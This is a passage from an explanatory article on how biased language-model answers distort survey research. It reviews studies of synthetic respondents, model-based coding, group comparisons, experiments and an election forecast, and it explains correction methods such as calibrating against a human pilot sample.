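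The evidence about deletion is also weak, since 11.1% of 46 answers is only about five. A gap of this size has a *p*-value of roughly 0.01 when tested alone, which would not be significant after a Holm correction for ten themes. The overall mix of themes did differ significantly between the two groups (*p* = 0.005). But nearly all the suspected AI answers came from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, while nearly all the others came from Prolific, another site for paid surveys, so differences between the sites may explain some of the gap.

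Answer length could also explain part of the greater similarity. In the town with five problems, any two answers that name four of them must share at least three, while two residents who name one each share a topic a fifth of the time. Comparing answers with the same number of themes would show how much similarity remains, but Xu and Malkin did not do this.

Another of their questions avoids the length problem because it asks for only one person: "If you could have dinner with anyone, who would it be?" Of the 46 suspected AI answers, 16 (35%) named a scientist or technologist, compared with one of the 153 others (0.7%). Six named the computing pioneer Alan Turing and five named Leonardo da Vinci. Performers such as Taylor Swift appeared in 19% of the other answers but in only one suspected AI answer.

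### What worries Germany?

The German comparison covers more topics and far more answers. The human answers came from the German Longitudinal Election Study, which repeatedly asks the same people the same questions. Ma and colleagues gave three models each respondent's age, gender, party, region, schooling and vocational training, and asked for the country's most important problem in one concise sentence. People and Gemma both named 1.03 topics on average, compared with 1.20 for Llama 2 and 1.33 for Mixtral, so answer length matters much less here than in the drone study.

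The table gives each topic's share of mentions in November 2019. It covers the nine topics that people named most or on which people and models differed most.

| Topic | People | Llama 2 | Mixtral | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social policy | 24.8% | 16.0% | 12.2% | 1.2% |
| Migration and integration | 24.1% | 8.6% | 14.9% | 7.2% |
| Environment | 14.6% | 14.8% | 35.3% | 1.2% |
| Economy | 9.0% | 20.2% | 14.8% | 4.9% |
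| Security | 7.9% | 1.8% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| Political system | 7.5% | 15.7% | 2.6% | 1.4% |
| Values, political culture and social criticism | 3.8% | 15.6% | 8.3% | 10.8% |
| Foreign policy | 1.3% | 2.0% | 0.3% | 28.8% |
| Health | 1.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% | 41.6% |

All three models raised values and political culture too often, and migration, security and social policy too rarely. They differed on other topics. Mixtral mentioned the environment more than twice as often as people did, while Gemma hardly mentioned it.

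Gemma's figure for health is high because it wrote about COVID-19 in 42% of its answers, although the prompt set the date before the pandemic. Shares of mentions add up to 100%, so this excess lowers every other topic's share. Leaving health out raises migration's share of Gemma's mentions from 7% to 12%, still only half the human share, so the excess only partly explains why Gemma mentions migration less than people do.

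Ma and colleagues repeated the test with Llama 2 on ten rounds of the survey, from November 2019 to December 2021. In every round, the model mentioned migration and security less often than people did, and values and political culture more often. It mentioned social policy less often than people in three rounds and more often in seven. In spring 2020, health made up 59.5% of people's mentions and 92.4% of the model's, which shows how a model can follow a real shift in opinion but exaggerate it. By December 2021 the error had reversed, and health made up 57.9% of people's mentions and 32.0% of the model's.

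The persona prompts affected which topics Llama 2 brought up too often. When the prompt gave only the date and said that the respondent was German, the model brought up social policy 24 percentage points less often than people did and migration 17 points less often, but health 22 points more often and values 4 points more often. With the full personas, social policy was only 7 points too low and health 2 points too high, but migration was still 15 points too low and the excess on values grew to 10 points. A lean measured with persona prompts may therefore not predict the lean of default answers well.

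Some of these gaps may come from how the answers were coded. The survey's coders classified the human answers, while Ma and colleagues labelled 1,500 AI answers by hand and trained a program to sort the rest. The program performed well on AI answers it hadn't seen, but that doesn't show it would have sorted the human answers as the survey's coders did. When a person writes "migration", the answer is easy to classify. But one Llama 2 answer mentioned growing insecurity and fear in society, which a coder could place under values, security or social policy. Vague answers like this could inflate the count for a broad category such as values and political culture, though they are less likely to explain why the models seldom mentioned migration.

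All three models are old as of December 2026. Repeating the study with current models would take only the published survey and a shared codebook.

### Boxes that no simulated respondent ticks

Survey researchers often replace an open question with a list of options and ask people to pick all that apply. This removes the coding problem, but models still tend to pick certain options and leave out others.

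In *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, Doudkin (2026) gave such lists to panels of up to 500 simulated respondents, each described by four demographic details. The main analysis used three lists, on Americans' media use, Americans' recent life events and the issues facing Germany. Each list went to three to five models. This produced 128 combinations of option and model, and in 66 of them no simulated respondent chose the option.

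Many people had chosen some of these options. Immigration was a leading issue for 23% of Germans, but for nobody in two of the three AI panels. Nobody in any of the three panels chose government debt, though 12% of Germans did. On the list of life events, 22% of Americans had visited an emergency room, but two of the five models produced nobody who had. The worst German panel left out options that accounted for more than half of all the choices people had made.

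The number of options picked doesn't explain this. On the German list, which allowed two choices, people picked 1.91 options on average and every model picked 2.00. On several other lists, the models picked more options than people did but still left some unpicked. On a cost-of-living question, for instance, people picked 2.7 options and the models between 4.2 and 5.1. There were also 15 cases, across all six lists that Doudkin tried, in which every simulated respondent picked the same option.

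The models had better information about these topics than their choices suggest. When asked to estimate what percentage of the population would choose each option, without simulating a respondent, they were off by 6.3 percentage points on average, compared with 12.4 for the simulated panels. Asking each simulated respondent how likely they were to choose each option also left no option at zero. This is partly automatic, because a single answer of 1% keeps an option above zero. On the German list, two of the three models gave probabilities that added up to more than six choices per person, although respondents could choose at most two.

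An option can also go unchosen because the panel is less varied than its size suggests. The 500 respondents had only 57 to 120 distinct descriptions among them, and a model given the same description twice usually gave the same answer. Doudkin, whose company has a commercial interest in synthetic panels, ran the life-events list a second time with one model, and the number of unchosen options went from nine to eight. Such gaps therefore recur across runs, even if the exact percentages change.

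The polling firm Verasight found similar gaps with fuller personas, which included income, ideology and past vote. In its *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026), GPT-5.2 answered as each of 2,000 American adults. For 27 of the 77 options on pick-all-that-apply lists, more than 5% of people chose the option but fewer than 1% of the simulated respondents did. The model never chose 24 of the 77. Four of those 24 were each chosen by more than 30% of people, including one chosen by 40%.

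GPT-5.2 often ticked only one or two boxes, so part of the shortfall comes from its short answers. But an option the model never picks has a share of zero by either count, and if 40% of people pick an option, short answers alone would not explain why the model never does. Morris and Leff suggest that the model settles on a few obvious answers instead of considering each option separately.

### When the model is the analyst

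Researchers also use models to sort what people have said by topic. If a model favours some topics when it writes, it might also favour them when it reads. A comparison of AI and human answers that relies on this sorting could miss a real excess or show one that doesn't exist.

In *Human vs. LLM-Based Thematic Analysis for Digital Mental Health Research*, Parkington, Teferra and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o in this role on their interviews with 99 healthcare workers about a virtual-reality simulation of stressful decisions. Human researchers and two versions of GPT-4o, one of which could consult a guide to the method, each drew up codes from all the interviews, applied them to 20 interviews, and summarised the results as themes.

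The human researchers found nine themes and each version of GPT-4o found six. A third of the human themes were missing from both AI lists. Of the 428 interview passages that the humans marked as relevant, both versions missed 190 (44%). The humans put more weight on the workers' emotional distress and personal circumstances, while GPT-4o put more on systems and procedures.

Some themes may be missing because GPT-4o grouped its material into a shorter list, and any shorter list leaves something out. The human list is also an imperfect standard. Two human coders agreed well on how to apply its codes (κ = 0.84), but their agreement doesn't show that the list is complete. The models also raised ethical considerations, which had no code of their own in the human scheme for these questions, though the researchers had covered them under a separate question in the larger study. Asking both sides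 for the same number of themes would make the comparison fairer.

Short survey answers are easier to code than interviews, but results still vary, seemingly with the topic, the model, the prompt and possibly the language. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (2025), which had models code Germans' reasons for taking part in surveys, warns that AI coding could give a very different picture from human coding. It contrasts this with earlier work on British answers about the most important problem, where models given a full coding scheme of over 50 categories did much better than older automatic methods.

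One precaution is to use several models. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a study of what software developers want from AI, had models from three providers independently code every answer with a fixed codebook. This guards against errors specific to one provider's model, but not against errors that all three share. A comparison of topic shares should therefore also have people code a random sample of both the human and the AI answers, to check whether the models miss or add topics more often in one set than in the other.

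### Whose topics are they?

A topic that AI answers mention too often may matter more to one group of people than to another. But the most over-mentioned topic is a poor guide to whether a model's answers lean toward a group, as in the invented figures below for a town's biggest problem.

| Topic | Women | Men | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health care | 30% | 20% | 40% |
| Schools | 25% | 20% | 5% |
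| Crime | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Taxes | 15% | 25% | 30% |
| Roads | 10% | 15% | 5% |

With equal numbers of women and men, 25% of the town names health care, and the model names it 15 points more often. That excess leans toward women, who name health care more often than men do. But the model also names taxes too often, a topic men name more than women do, and it names schools too rarely. The average log-likelihood ratio over all its mentions is 0.00, the same as for the town as a whole, so its choice of topics leans toward neither women nor men.

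None of the topic comparisons above includes this calculation. Xu and Malkin did not report whether the people who wanted their data deleted were mainly women or men, and the preference for scientists as dinner guests is not obviously tied to any one group of people.

The closest study is the German one, in which Ma and colleagues compared the topics people in each group raised with the topics models raised when told to answer as members of that group. They used the Jensen-Shannon distance, where a lower number means a closer match. Llama 2 matched women slightly better than men (0.279 against 0.300), as did Mixtral (0.279 against 0.325), while Gemma matched both about equally badly (0.619 and 0.617). Because the models were given personas, these figures don't describe their default answers.

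The models' imitations also exaggerated the link between gender and topic. Cramér's V measures such links on a scale from 0, if two traits are unrelated, to 1, if one determines the other. It was 0.08 among real Germans, but for Llama 2 it was 0.16 with full personas and 0.20 when the prompt gave only the person's gender. A topic that looks typical of women in a model's answers may therefore be much less typical of real women.

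Llama 2 imitated supporters of the Greens and the Left better than the variety of their answers would predict, and supporters of the right-wing AfD worse. Mixtral matched Green supporters worst. The study does not break the topics down by party, so it does not show whether Llama 2's poor match with AfD supporters is connected to its neglect of migration and security. The survey recorded each respondent's gender and party alongside their answer, so researchers could calculate how often each group raised each topic and compare those shares with the default answers of current models.

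## What goes wrong when leaning answers stand in for people in research?

When researchers use a model's answers in place of people's, the model's lean becomes part of their results. It can shift an average, create or hide differences between groups, or reverse the apparent link between a trait and an opinion. The usual margin of error does not account for this lean.

### Why researchers hoped it would work

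Surveys are slow and expensive, and few people answer them. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* estimates that 0.5 to 2% of Americans complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. It also notes that Gallup has begun researching simulated respondents for its own business. Some companies already ask AI what the public thinks instead of people, according to the Pew Research Center.

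The method goes back to *Out of One, Many*, in which Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3 the backgrounds of real survey respondents, written in the first person, and had it answer as each of them. They called this silicon sampling. It was meant to overcome an obvious objection, which is that the people who write on the internet are not a cross-section of the public. Because the researcher chooses the backgrounds, each kind of person can appear in the right proportion:

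share who say yes = Σ (share of the public with background *b*) × (chance that the model says yes when given *b*)

Suppose 40% of a town's residents are young and 60% are older. If 80% of the young residents and 30% of the older ones want the library to open on Sundays, then 50% of all residents do. If young people wrote 70% of the text a model learned from, a model that mirrored the text would answer yes 65% of the time. If the model were given personas that were 40% young and 60% older, it would answer yes 50% of the time, which matches the town.

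This corrects only the first factor in the formula. If the model gives a yes answer 50% of the time instead of 30% when told to respond as an older resident, the estimate rises to 62%, however carefully the researcher matched the personas to the town. Silicon sampling therefore depends on the model answering as people with each persona's background would.

In encouraging early results, GPT-3's answers matched 90% of the respondents' actual votes, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?*. But most Americans vote for the party they identify with, so anyone who knew the respondents' parties could have guessed most of their votes. GPT-3's training text may also have included information about the elections.

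### A wrong average with a tiny margin of error

Lam, Voo and Ma (2026), in *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling*, tested a much newer model on a less-studied public. They took 2,012 people who had answered the World Values Survey in Singapore and described each to GPT-5.4 with 14 details, such as age, religion, job and home language. The model answered 30 times as each person, which produced 60,360 synthetic respondents. Lam and colleagues did this twice, once with the questions split over many prompts and once with the whole questionnaire in a single prompt.

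On 27 questions about immigration and morals, the synthetic averages differed from the human ones by 0.40 standard deviations with split prompts and 0.37 with a single prompt. Lam and colleagues call this moderately faithful. But on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, a difference of 0.4 standard deviations is 20 percentage points.

The table shows some of the larger errors. The immigration questions use a scale from 0 (disagree) to 2 (agree), and the moral questions use a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable).

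| Question | Singaporeans | GPT-5.4, split prompts | GPT-5.4, single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration fills important jobs | 1.24 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Immigration gives asylum to the persecuted | 0.52 | 1.76 | 1.30 |
| Divorce | 4.14 | 6.02 | 6.24 |
| Homosexuality | 3.38 | 5.05 | 4.20 |
| Benefits fraud | 2.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Taking bribes | 1.39 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The synthetic Singaporeans were generally more favourable to immigration than the real ones and more accepting of divorce and homosexuality, but stricter about dishonesty and violence. Both ways of prompting erred in the same direction on 24 of the 27 questions, so most of the lean did not come from how the researchers divided up the questionnaire. Some of it could reflect changes in Singapore, because the human answers date from 2017 to 2022, but the prompt set the year as 2020.

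The synthetic respondents averaged 2.00 on a scale that ends at 2, so practically all of them agreed that immigrants fill important jobs. When Lam and colleagues studied how answers to different questions relate to each other, they had to leave out questions whose answers didn't vary. Judging by the number of pairs they analysed, they dropped seven of the 27 questions.

A preference for the most common answer would produce some of these misses. Most Singaporeans say taking bribes is never justifiable, but a less strict minority pulls the average up to 1.39. The synthetic sample has no such minority, so its average is 1.00.

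The standard margin of error does not reflect any of this. For the asylum question, the textbook formula gives a margin of at most 0.005 with 60,360 answers. With split prompts, the average was off by 1.24, more than 200 times that margin.

More synthetic respondents, like more samples of a single question, shrink only the second part of the typical error:

(typical error)² = lean² + (standard deviation)² / number of respondents

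Suppose half of a town supports a new tram line, and the model says yes 60% of the time.

| Synthetic respondents | Reported margin of error | Chance that the 95% interval contains the true 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.6 points | 46% |
| 400 | ±4.8 points | 2% |
| 1,000 | ±3.0 points | practically 0% |

The last column would be about 95% in every row if the respondents were people drawn at random. When a leaning model replaces them, a larger sample makes the researcher more likely to rule out the true value.

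### Groups that differ too much or too little

How far a model leans varies between groups of people, so comparisons between those groups can be wrong. If the lean were the same for everyone, it would cancel out when the researcher subtracted one group's average from the other's.

*Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center report, compared high-quality opinion polls with synthetic surveys of digital twins, which are synthetic respondents each modelled on a particular person. The synthetic surveys estimated the public mood poorly and were especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

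These two groups mostly vote for opposing parties, so a lean toward one party's voters would not by itself explain why the twins did badly on both. Stereotyping might explain it, because a model that gives all Black adults the views typical of Democrats would misrepresent the many who don't hold those views, even if it leaned toward Democrats in general.

Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, reports that the twins also made demographic groups look more different than they are and made some answers look nearly universal. Both errors could occur if a model correctly identified the most common answer in each group, then gave that answer every time.

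| Question | Younger residents who say yes | Older residents who say yes | Real gap | Gap in the model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the library on Sundays | 60% | 45% | 15 points | 100 points |
| Open a night shelter | 75% | 55% | 20 points | 0 points |

The model's answers on Sunday opening are yes for every younger resident and no for every older one. Its answers on the night shelter are yes for everybody. Giving everyone in an age group the same answer turns a modest difference between the groups into total opposition on the first question and erases a larger difference on the second.

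Studies have found that models can make differences between groups too large or too small. GPT-3.5 Turbo exaggerated the gap between men's and women's ratings of harm, while several later models nearly erased it. In Verasight's election test, GPT-6 Sol usually got the direction of demographic divides right (a correlation of 0.79 with a large voter poll) but made them too small. Verasight used the model's probabilities for each candidate instead of a single chosen answer, which may explain why the divides did not grow as they did in Pew's surveys. The two projects also differed in their models, personas and questions, so the cause is uncertain.

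The groups a model represents worst vary by country. Lam and colleagues cite work on Singapore by Tan et al. (2026), in which synthetic answers were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas, and much less accurate for Malays aged 35 to 44. A researcher who used such answers to compare Chinese and Malay opinion could mistake the difference in accuracy for a difference in views.

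### Links that point the wrong way

Social scientists often want to know which traits go with an opinion. They use regression, which estimates how much an answer changes with one trait, such as education, when the other traits stay the same. The result for each trait is its coefficient. If a researcher fits an ordinary linear regression to the same people's real and synthetic answers, the coefficients have an exact relation:

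synthetic coefficient = human coefficient + coefficient of the model's errors

The last term comes from a regression of the model's errors on the same traits. It is zero if the model errs by the same amount for everybody. But suppose support for a local tax really rises by 2 points with each step of education, while the model's overestimate of support shrinks by 3 points. In the synthetic data, support then falls by 1 point per step, and the researcher draws the opposite conclusion about education.

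Bisbee et al. (2024), whose criticism Verasight cites, measured how often this happens. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo answer as 7,530 people from the 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies, 30 times each. They gave the model each person's age, race, gender, income, education, ideology and party, among other details, and asked it to rate groups such as Democrats, Muslims and immigrants from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

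Every overall average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, and the groups came out in nearly the right order. But falling within one standard deviation is a lenient test. With split prompts, 26 of the 27 averages in the Singapore study would also pass it, including several that would badly mislead a reader.

The regressions were much worse. Of all the coefficients, 48% differed significantly from those for real respondents, and 32% of these, or about 15% of the total, had the opposite sign. The model relied heavily on politics. It reproduced the links with ideology best, but it overstated how hostile Democrats and Republicans were to each other, with errors of 10 to 20 points on some ratings.

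GPT-3.5 Turbo is an old model, but the test should have been easy because it used a well-known American survey from years covered by the training text. The newer GPT-5.4 had a similar weakness in Singapore. When Lam and colleagues mapped which answers tended to come from the same people, the synthetic map looked little like the human one, although many of the synthetic averages were fairly close to the human averages.

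Synthetic answers can also lead researchers to plan a human survey badly. Bisbee and colleagues considered a study of whether Americans had become more hostile to the opposing party since 2012, with hostility measured as the gap between their ratings of the two parties.

| | Real respondents | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in the gap since 2012 | 7.8 points | 12.5 points |
| Standard deviation | 31.4 | 16.1 |
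| People needed for a 99% chance of detecting the increase | about 300 | 33 |

The model's answers showed a larger change and less variation than people's answers do, and both errors made the required sample look smaller than it was. With 33 real people, the study would have less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the increase. The same prompt also gave a different distribution of answers in July 2023 than in April.

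### Experiments: the direction is easier than the size

An experiment compares people randomly assigned to different conditions, such as reading a news headline with or without a warning. If a model's answers lean equally in both conditions, the lean cancels out, so models might predict experimental results better than they predict public opinion. But the lean does not cancel out if the warning changes the model's answers more or less than it changes people's.

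*Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (Hoq and Weninger, 2026) tested this on an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political headlines from 0 to 10. About half of them also saw an AI-generated label, such as "Inaccurate" or "Somewhat Accurate". Three models then rated the same headlines in the role of each participant, given that person's political affiliation and, where available, other details such as age and education.

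| | People | GPT-5.2 | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in ratings explained by seeing labels | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 16.8% |
| Gap between headlines favouring one's own side and the other side | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.18 | about 0 |
| Correlation with how people's ratings changed, across headlines and groups | – | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.72 |

The labels raised ratings overall in all three models, as they did in people. But they accounted for about 56 times as much of the variation in Llama's ratings as in people's. Llama also showed no preference for headlines that favoured the persona's side, although people clearly preferred headlines that favoured their own.

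A researcher who relied on Llama to plan the human experiment would recruit only about one participant for every 70 needed. Part of the exaggeration in effect size may come from setting the temperature to 0, which removed random variation from the model's ratings and so made any effect a larger share of the remaining variation.

GPT-5.2 came close to people on every measure in the table, so the finding that AI stand-ins get the direction right but the size wrong applies mainly to the two small models here. One experiment cannot show whether GPT-5.2 would do as well in others. The direction was also fairly easy to predict, because the labels indicated how accurate a headline was.

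Cui et al. (2025), summarised by Hoq and Weninger, ran a larger test covering dozens of published psychology experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 73 to 81% of the main effects, which is strong evidence that models can predict many experimental results. It reproduced only 46 to 63% of the interactions, where an effect differs between groups or conditions. For example, a warning might persuade one party's supporters more than the other's.

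GPT-4's answers also tended to show larger effects than people's did, and they showed significant effects in some cases where the original studies had found none. This makes the success rate harder to interpret. If most published experiments report an effect, a model whose answers nearly always show one will reproduce many of them. A fair score would also include how often the model's answers show no effect when the original study found none.

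### An election that the model could not have read about

In most of these tests, the human results already existed when the developers trained the model, so a correct answer could come from its training data. Verasight avoided this problem by forecasting 14 competitive US Senate elections in 2026.

The forecast started from a table estimating how many people have each of 21 million combinations of traits. Verasight adjusted the table to fit the 2024 election result and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification, then drew 1,000 personas for each state. GPT-6 Sol estimated the probability that each persona would vote for each candidate. Verasight finalized the forecasts five weeks before the election. It later compared preliminary results with the forecasts and with polling averages from the same date as the forecasts.

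| | Synthetic respondents | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error after subtracting the lean | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The third row can be calculated from the first two, because the squared typical error equals the squared lean plus the squared remaining error. The lean accounts for about 47% of the squared error for synthetic respondents and 35% for polls. Much of the synthetic forecast's disadvantage therefore came from a shift in one direction across the 14 races.

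The shift was toward Republicans, the opposite of the liberal lean that several studies have found in default answers. Polls from the same date leaned the same way, so part of the error may reflect voters who changed their minds in the last five weeks. Adjusting to the 2024 result may also have made the personas too similar to that year's voters. The model's errors were largest for young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024.

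Verasight sells surveys of people, so it has a commercial interest in this result. The difference is also fairly small for 14 elections that share the same national mood, and one extra correct winner is very weak evidence. A typical error of 8.3 points in the margin means an error of only about 4 points in each party's share of the vote, which is respectable for a method that interviewed nobody about these races. But the method depended on human surveys, because the personas' party identification came from Pew.

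Verasight points out that elections may also make the method look more accurate than it is. A persona's party and past vote are good predictors of how that person will vote, but much weaker predictors of what they think of a new tram line.

### Do fuller descriptions help?

A short description leaves much about a person unknown. Two 45-year-old nurses in the same town, with the same income and religion, may disagree about almost everything. The model has to fill in the rest, and what it fills in can lean to one side. More information should therefore help, especially if it comes from the person being simulated.

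Park et al. built agents from long interviews with real people. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* contrasts their more favourable results with its own. Verasight gave GPT-5 each person's voting record and answer to a related question, and asked it to reason before answering. The model still did not consistently reproduce the survey results, and the extra information sometimes made it less accurate.

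The two findings are compatible. A voting record reveals a person's party but little else, so it may lead the model to treat everyone with the same record alike. In a long interview, people explain their views in their own words and mention how they differ from others like them.

Researchers at the survey platform Prolific surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer topics and added interviews conducted by AI, as Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can’t replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* describes. They then compared simulations of the respondents based on no personal information, on demographic details, and on those details plus full interview transcripts. They concluded that simulated answers are suitable for exploratory work that needs only a rough direction, but cannot replace measurement.

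A fuller description of a person also does not guarantee an accurate copy of them. *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* (Gupta, 2026) reports on a study in which digital twins did not yet replicate the views of the people they were modelled on. The average across twins can still be correct if their errors cancel out, but a lean prevents this because most of the errors then fall on one side.

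Interviews also make synthetic respondents more expensive, when their main advantage is low cost. A researcher who has already spent hours with each person could have asked the survey questions directly. The expense makes more sense if many later studies use the same interviews, but people's opinions may change between studies, and the agents can represent only the kinds of people who agreed to an interview.

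Several of the sceptical results come from organisations that survey people for a living. Pew says it considers speaking to the public essential to measuring public opinion, and NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* makes a similar case. These organisations know a great deal about surveys, but they also have an interest in the continued use of human respondents. The studies by Bisbee, Lam and Hoq and their colleagues, which do not come from survey companies, found similar problems.

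### Which uses can tolerate a lean

A lean in AI answers does a great deal of harm when researchers treat the answers themselves as their findings, but little when people check each result before anyone relies on it.

| Use | Does a lean spoil it? |
|---|---|
| Finding unclear questions in a draft questionnaire | Rarely, because the researcher can judge each reported problem |
| Suggesting hypotheses for a human study | Rarely, though it affects which ideas come up |
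| Guessing the direction of an experimental effect | Sometimes, if the lean differs between conditions |
| Choosing a sample size | Often, because the size of the effect and the spread both matter |
| Estimating what the public thinks | Yes |
| Estimating what a group thinks, or how groups differ | Yes, and a correct overall average does not rule it out |
| Finding which traits go with an opinion | Yes, unless the error is unrelated to those traits |

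Testing a questionnaire is the safest use of synthetic respondents. If one interprets "local services" as buses when the researcher meant schools, the researcher can see that the phrase is ambiguous, even if the model's opinions lean to one side. The page *synthetic respondents*, a review of such studies, lists testing questionnaires and generating hypotheses before a human study among the proposed uses.

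But a trial with synthetic respondents cannot show that a questionnaire has no problems, even though it can reveal some. The model may understand a technical word that confuses many people, and it may never choose an answer that a large minority would give. A researcher who removed every option the synthetic respondents ignored could remove some that real people need, since models often leave out topics that people raise.

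Rehearsing an experiment on a model is riskier. If the model's answers change with one version of a warning but not with another, the researcher has a reason to test the first version on people, but not to expect an effect of the same size or to drop the second version. The researcher should take the expected effect and the spread of answers from earlier human studies, because an error in either can leave the real study with too few participants.

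Estimating opinion offers no such safeguard, because the estimate is the final product. A business that wants to know whether most people prefer its new packaging might still get the right answer if the preference is strong and the lean is small. A 10-point lean would not change the majority if 75% of people preferred the new packaging, but it could if 55% did. The business would have to ask people to find out how large the lean is.

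The risk is greatest for groups that surveys seldom reach, such as recent immigrants or members of small religions. Researchers have the most to gain from synthetic respondents here, because real ones are hard to find. But the lack of human answers also means that nobody can measure how accurate the synthetic ones are. Checking them against a national poll would hardly help. If a group makes up 2% of a sample, a 30-point error about its views moves the overall result by only 0.6 points, so a synthetic survey could closely match the poll and still be badly wrong about that group.

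## Can researchers correct for the lean?

Researchers can correct for a model's lean in an estimate if they also ask some real people the same question. Without those human answers, they can make the model's answers more realistic, but they can't tell how much of the lean remains.

### Describing each person more fully

Persona prompts based on long interviews can come fairly close to people's own answers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes how Park et al. (2024) measured the accuracy of agents built from interviews with 1,000 people. People don't always repeat their survey answers, so Park's team divided each agent's accuracy by the person's consistency over two weeks. On the General Social Survey, the agents scored 85%. An agent that matched 68% of a person's answers would get that score if the person repeated 80% of their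 answers.

*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a task force report from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), says that the interview-based agents did better than agents based on a few traits. But an accuracy score doesn't show whether the remaining errors cancel out or mostly fall on one side. Persona details can also add errors, since synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate differences between groups, as Smith found.

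### Asking for the whole distribution

Researchers can ask a model what percentage of a group holds a view, a method called distribution elicitation. This recovers minority answers that simulated respondents leave out. Suppose a model gives a 55% probability that an older resident opposes a new swimming pool and 45% that they support it. If it always gives the likelier answer, every simulated older resident opposes the pool. If a researcher instead asks what percentage of older residents would support it, the model may answer 45%.

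Doudkin cites two studies in favour of asking a model to state a distribution of answers. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2025) found that models describe distributions of opinion better than they simulate them. Zhang et al. (2025) found that sampled answers were less likely to collapse onto a few typical ones when a model was asked to state a distribution.

Doudkin's own tests included two US lists on which respondents could tick as many options as they liked. On these lists, asking each simulated respondent for probabilities instead of ticks brought the results closer to people's in all eight comparisons, by 4.5 to 7.3 percentage points per option. On the list of life events, the average error was 8.8 to 11.8 points with ticks and 2.2 to 5.3 points with probabilities, depending on the model.

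On a German list that allowed only two choices, using probabilities increased the error for two of the three models, by 10.5 and 20.5 points. Those two models' probabilities added up to more than six choices per person. After the totals were scaled down to the permitted range, using probabilities reduced the error by 12.8 and 9.8 points instead. Doudkin devised this correction after seeing the results, so it still needs a test on new lists.

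A stated distribution can also be wrong, as when a model answers that 45% of older residents support the pool but only 30% do. To test the models on figures they couldn't have read, Doudkin calculated unpublished results for three narrow demographic groups. Using the national percentages as the estimate for each group gave an average error of 7.0 points, and neither the simulated respondents nor the models' direct estimates had a smaller average error. The models' success on national figures may therefore come partly from published results in their training text.

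### Training on survey answers

Researchers can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training, on survey questions and the answers that different groups gave. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions of Public Opinions* (2025) found that this markedly improved predictions of opinion, including for groups, topics and survey series that were not in the training data. The paper leaves open why the improvement carries over to these new cases and when it might fail. It may well fail when opinion has changed since the training surveys ended.

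Fine-tuning also uses up human answers that researchers could have used to measure the model's errors. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, Krsteski and colleagues (2025) compared ways to use a small set of human answers. They recommend generating the simulated answers with persona prompts and using most of the human answers to correct the final estimate. They suggest using all the human answers for fine-tuning only if the goal is a single model for follow-up questions.

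### Why a past match does not carry over

Many studies show that a model matched people on some questions, then use its answers to related questions in place of human ones. Hullman and colleagues argue that this method cannot support firm conclusions, however close the earlier match was.

One problem is that the model may have seen the earlier questions and results in its training text. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies that compared models with people. Only one of those studies tested predictions on new scenarios.

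Accuracy also varies by subject. In Cui et al.'s (2025) large test of published experiments, the share of main effects that a model reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for socially sensitive topics such as race and gender. A researcher who had checked the model only on other topics would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on these. Models also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

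Even small errors can spoil a result if they vary with the trait under study, as in the example of education and support for a local tax. Hullman and colleagues describe a simulation by Egami et al. (2024) in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. A regression using those labels was still off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

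To rule out such errors on a new question, a researcher would have to know how people answer it, and then wouldn't need the simulation.

Researchers can justify a more limited claim. They can list every version of a game, varying the number of players and the sums at stake, then compare the model's answers with people's on a random selection. The results give a fair estimate of the model's accuracy across the whole list, but not on games outside it. Hullman and colleagues credit Manning and Horton (2025) with a test of this kind.

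### Correcting an estimate with a human pilot

Statistical calibration measures the model's error on the new question itself. Suppose a town wants to know how many residents support the swimming pool.

1. The model answers as each of many thousands of residents, and 62% of these answers support the pool.
2. The researcher asks 200 real residents, drawn at random, and 54% support it.
3. The model answers as each of those same 200 people, and 63% of the answers support it.
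4. The model's error for these people is 63 − 54 = 9 points too high.
5. The corrected estimate is 62 − 9 = 53%.

The third step matters because 200 people never match the town exactly. The model's figure is 1 point higher for the pilot group than for the whole town, which suggests the group happens to include slightly more of the sort of people who support the pool. The correction therefore lowers the pilot's 54% to 53%.

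The size of the lean doesn't affect the corrected estimate. If the model were 20 points more favourable to the pool for everyone, its estimates would be 82% for the town and 83% for the pilot group. Subtracting the 29-point error from the town estimate would still give 53%. The same approach works for differences between experimental conditions and for regression coefficients.

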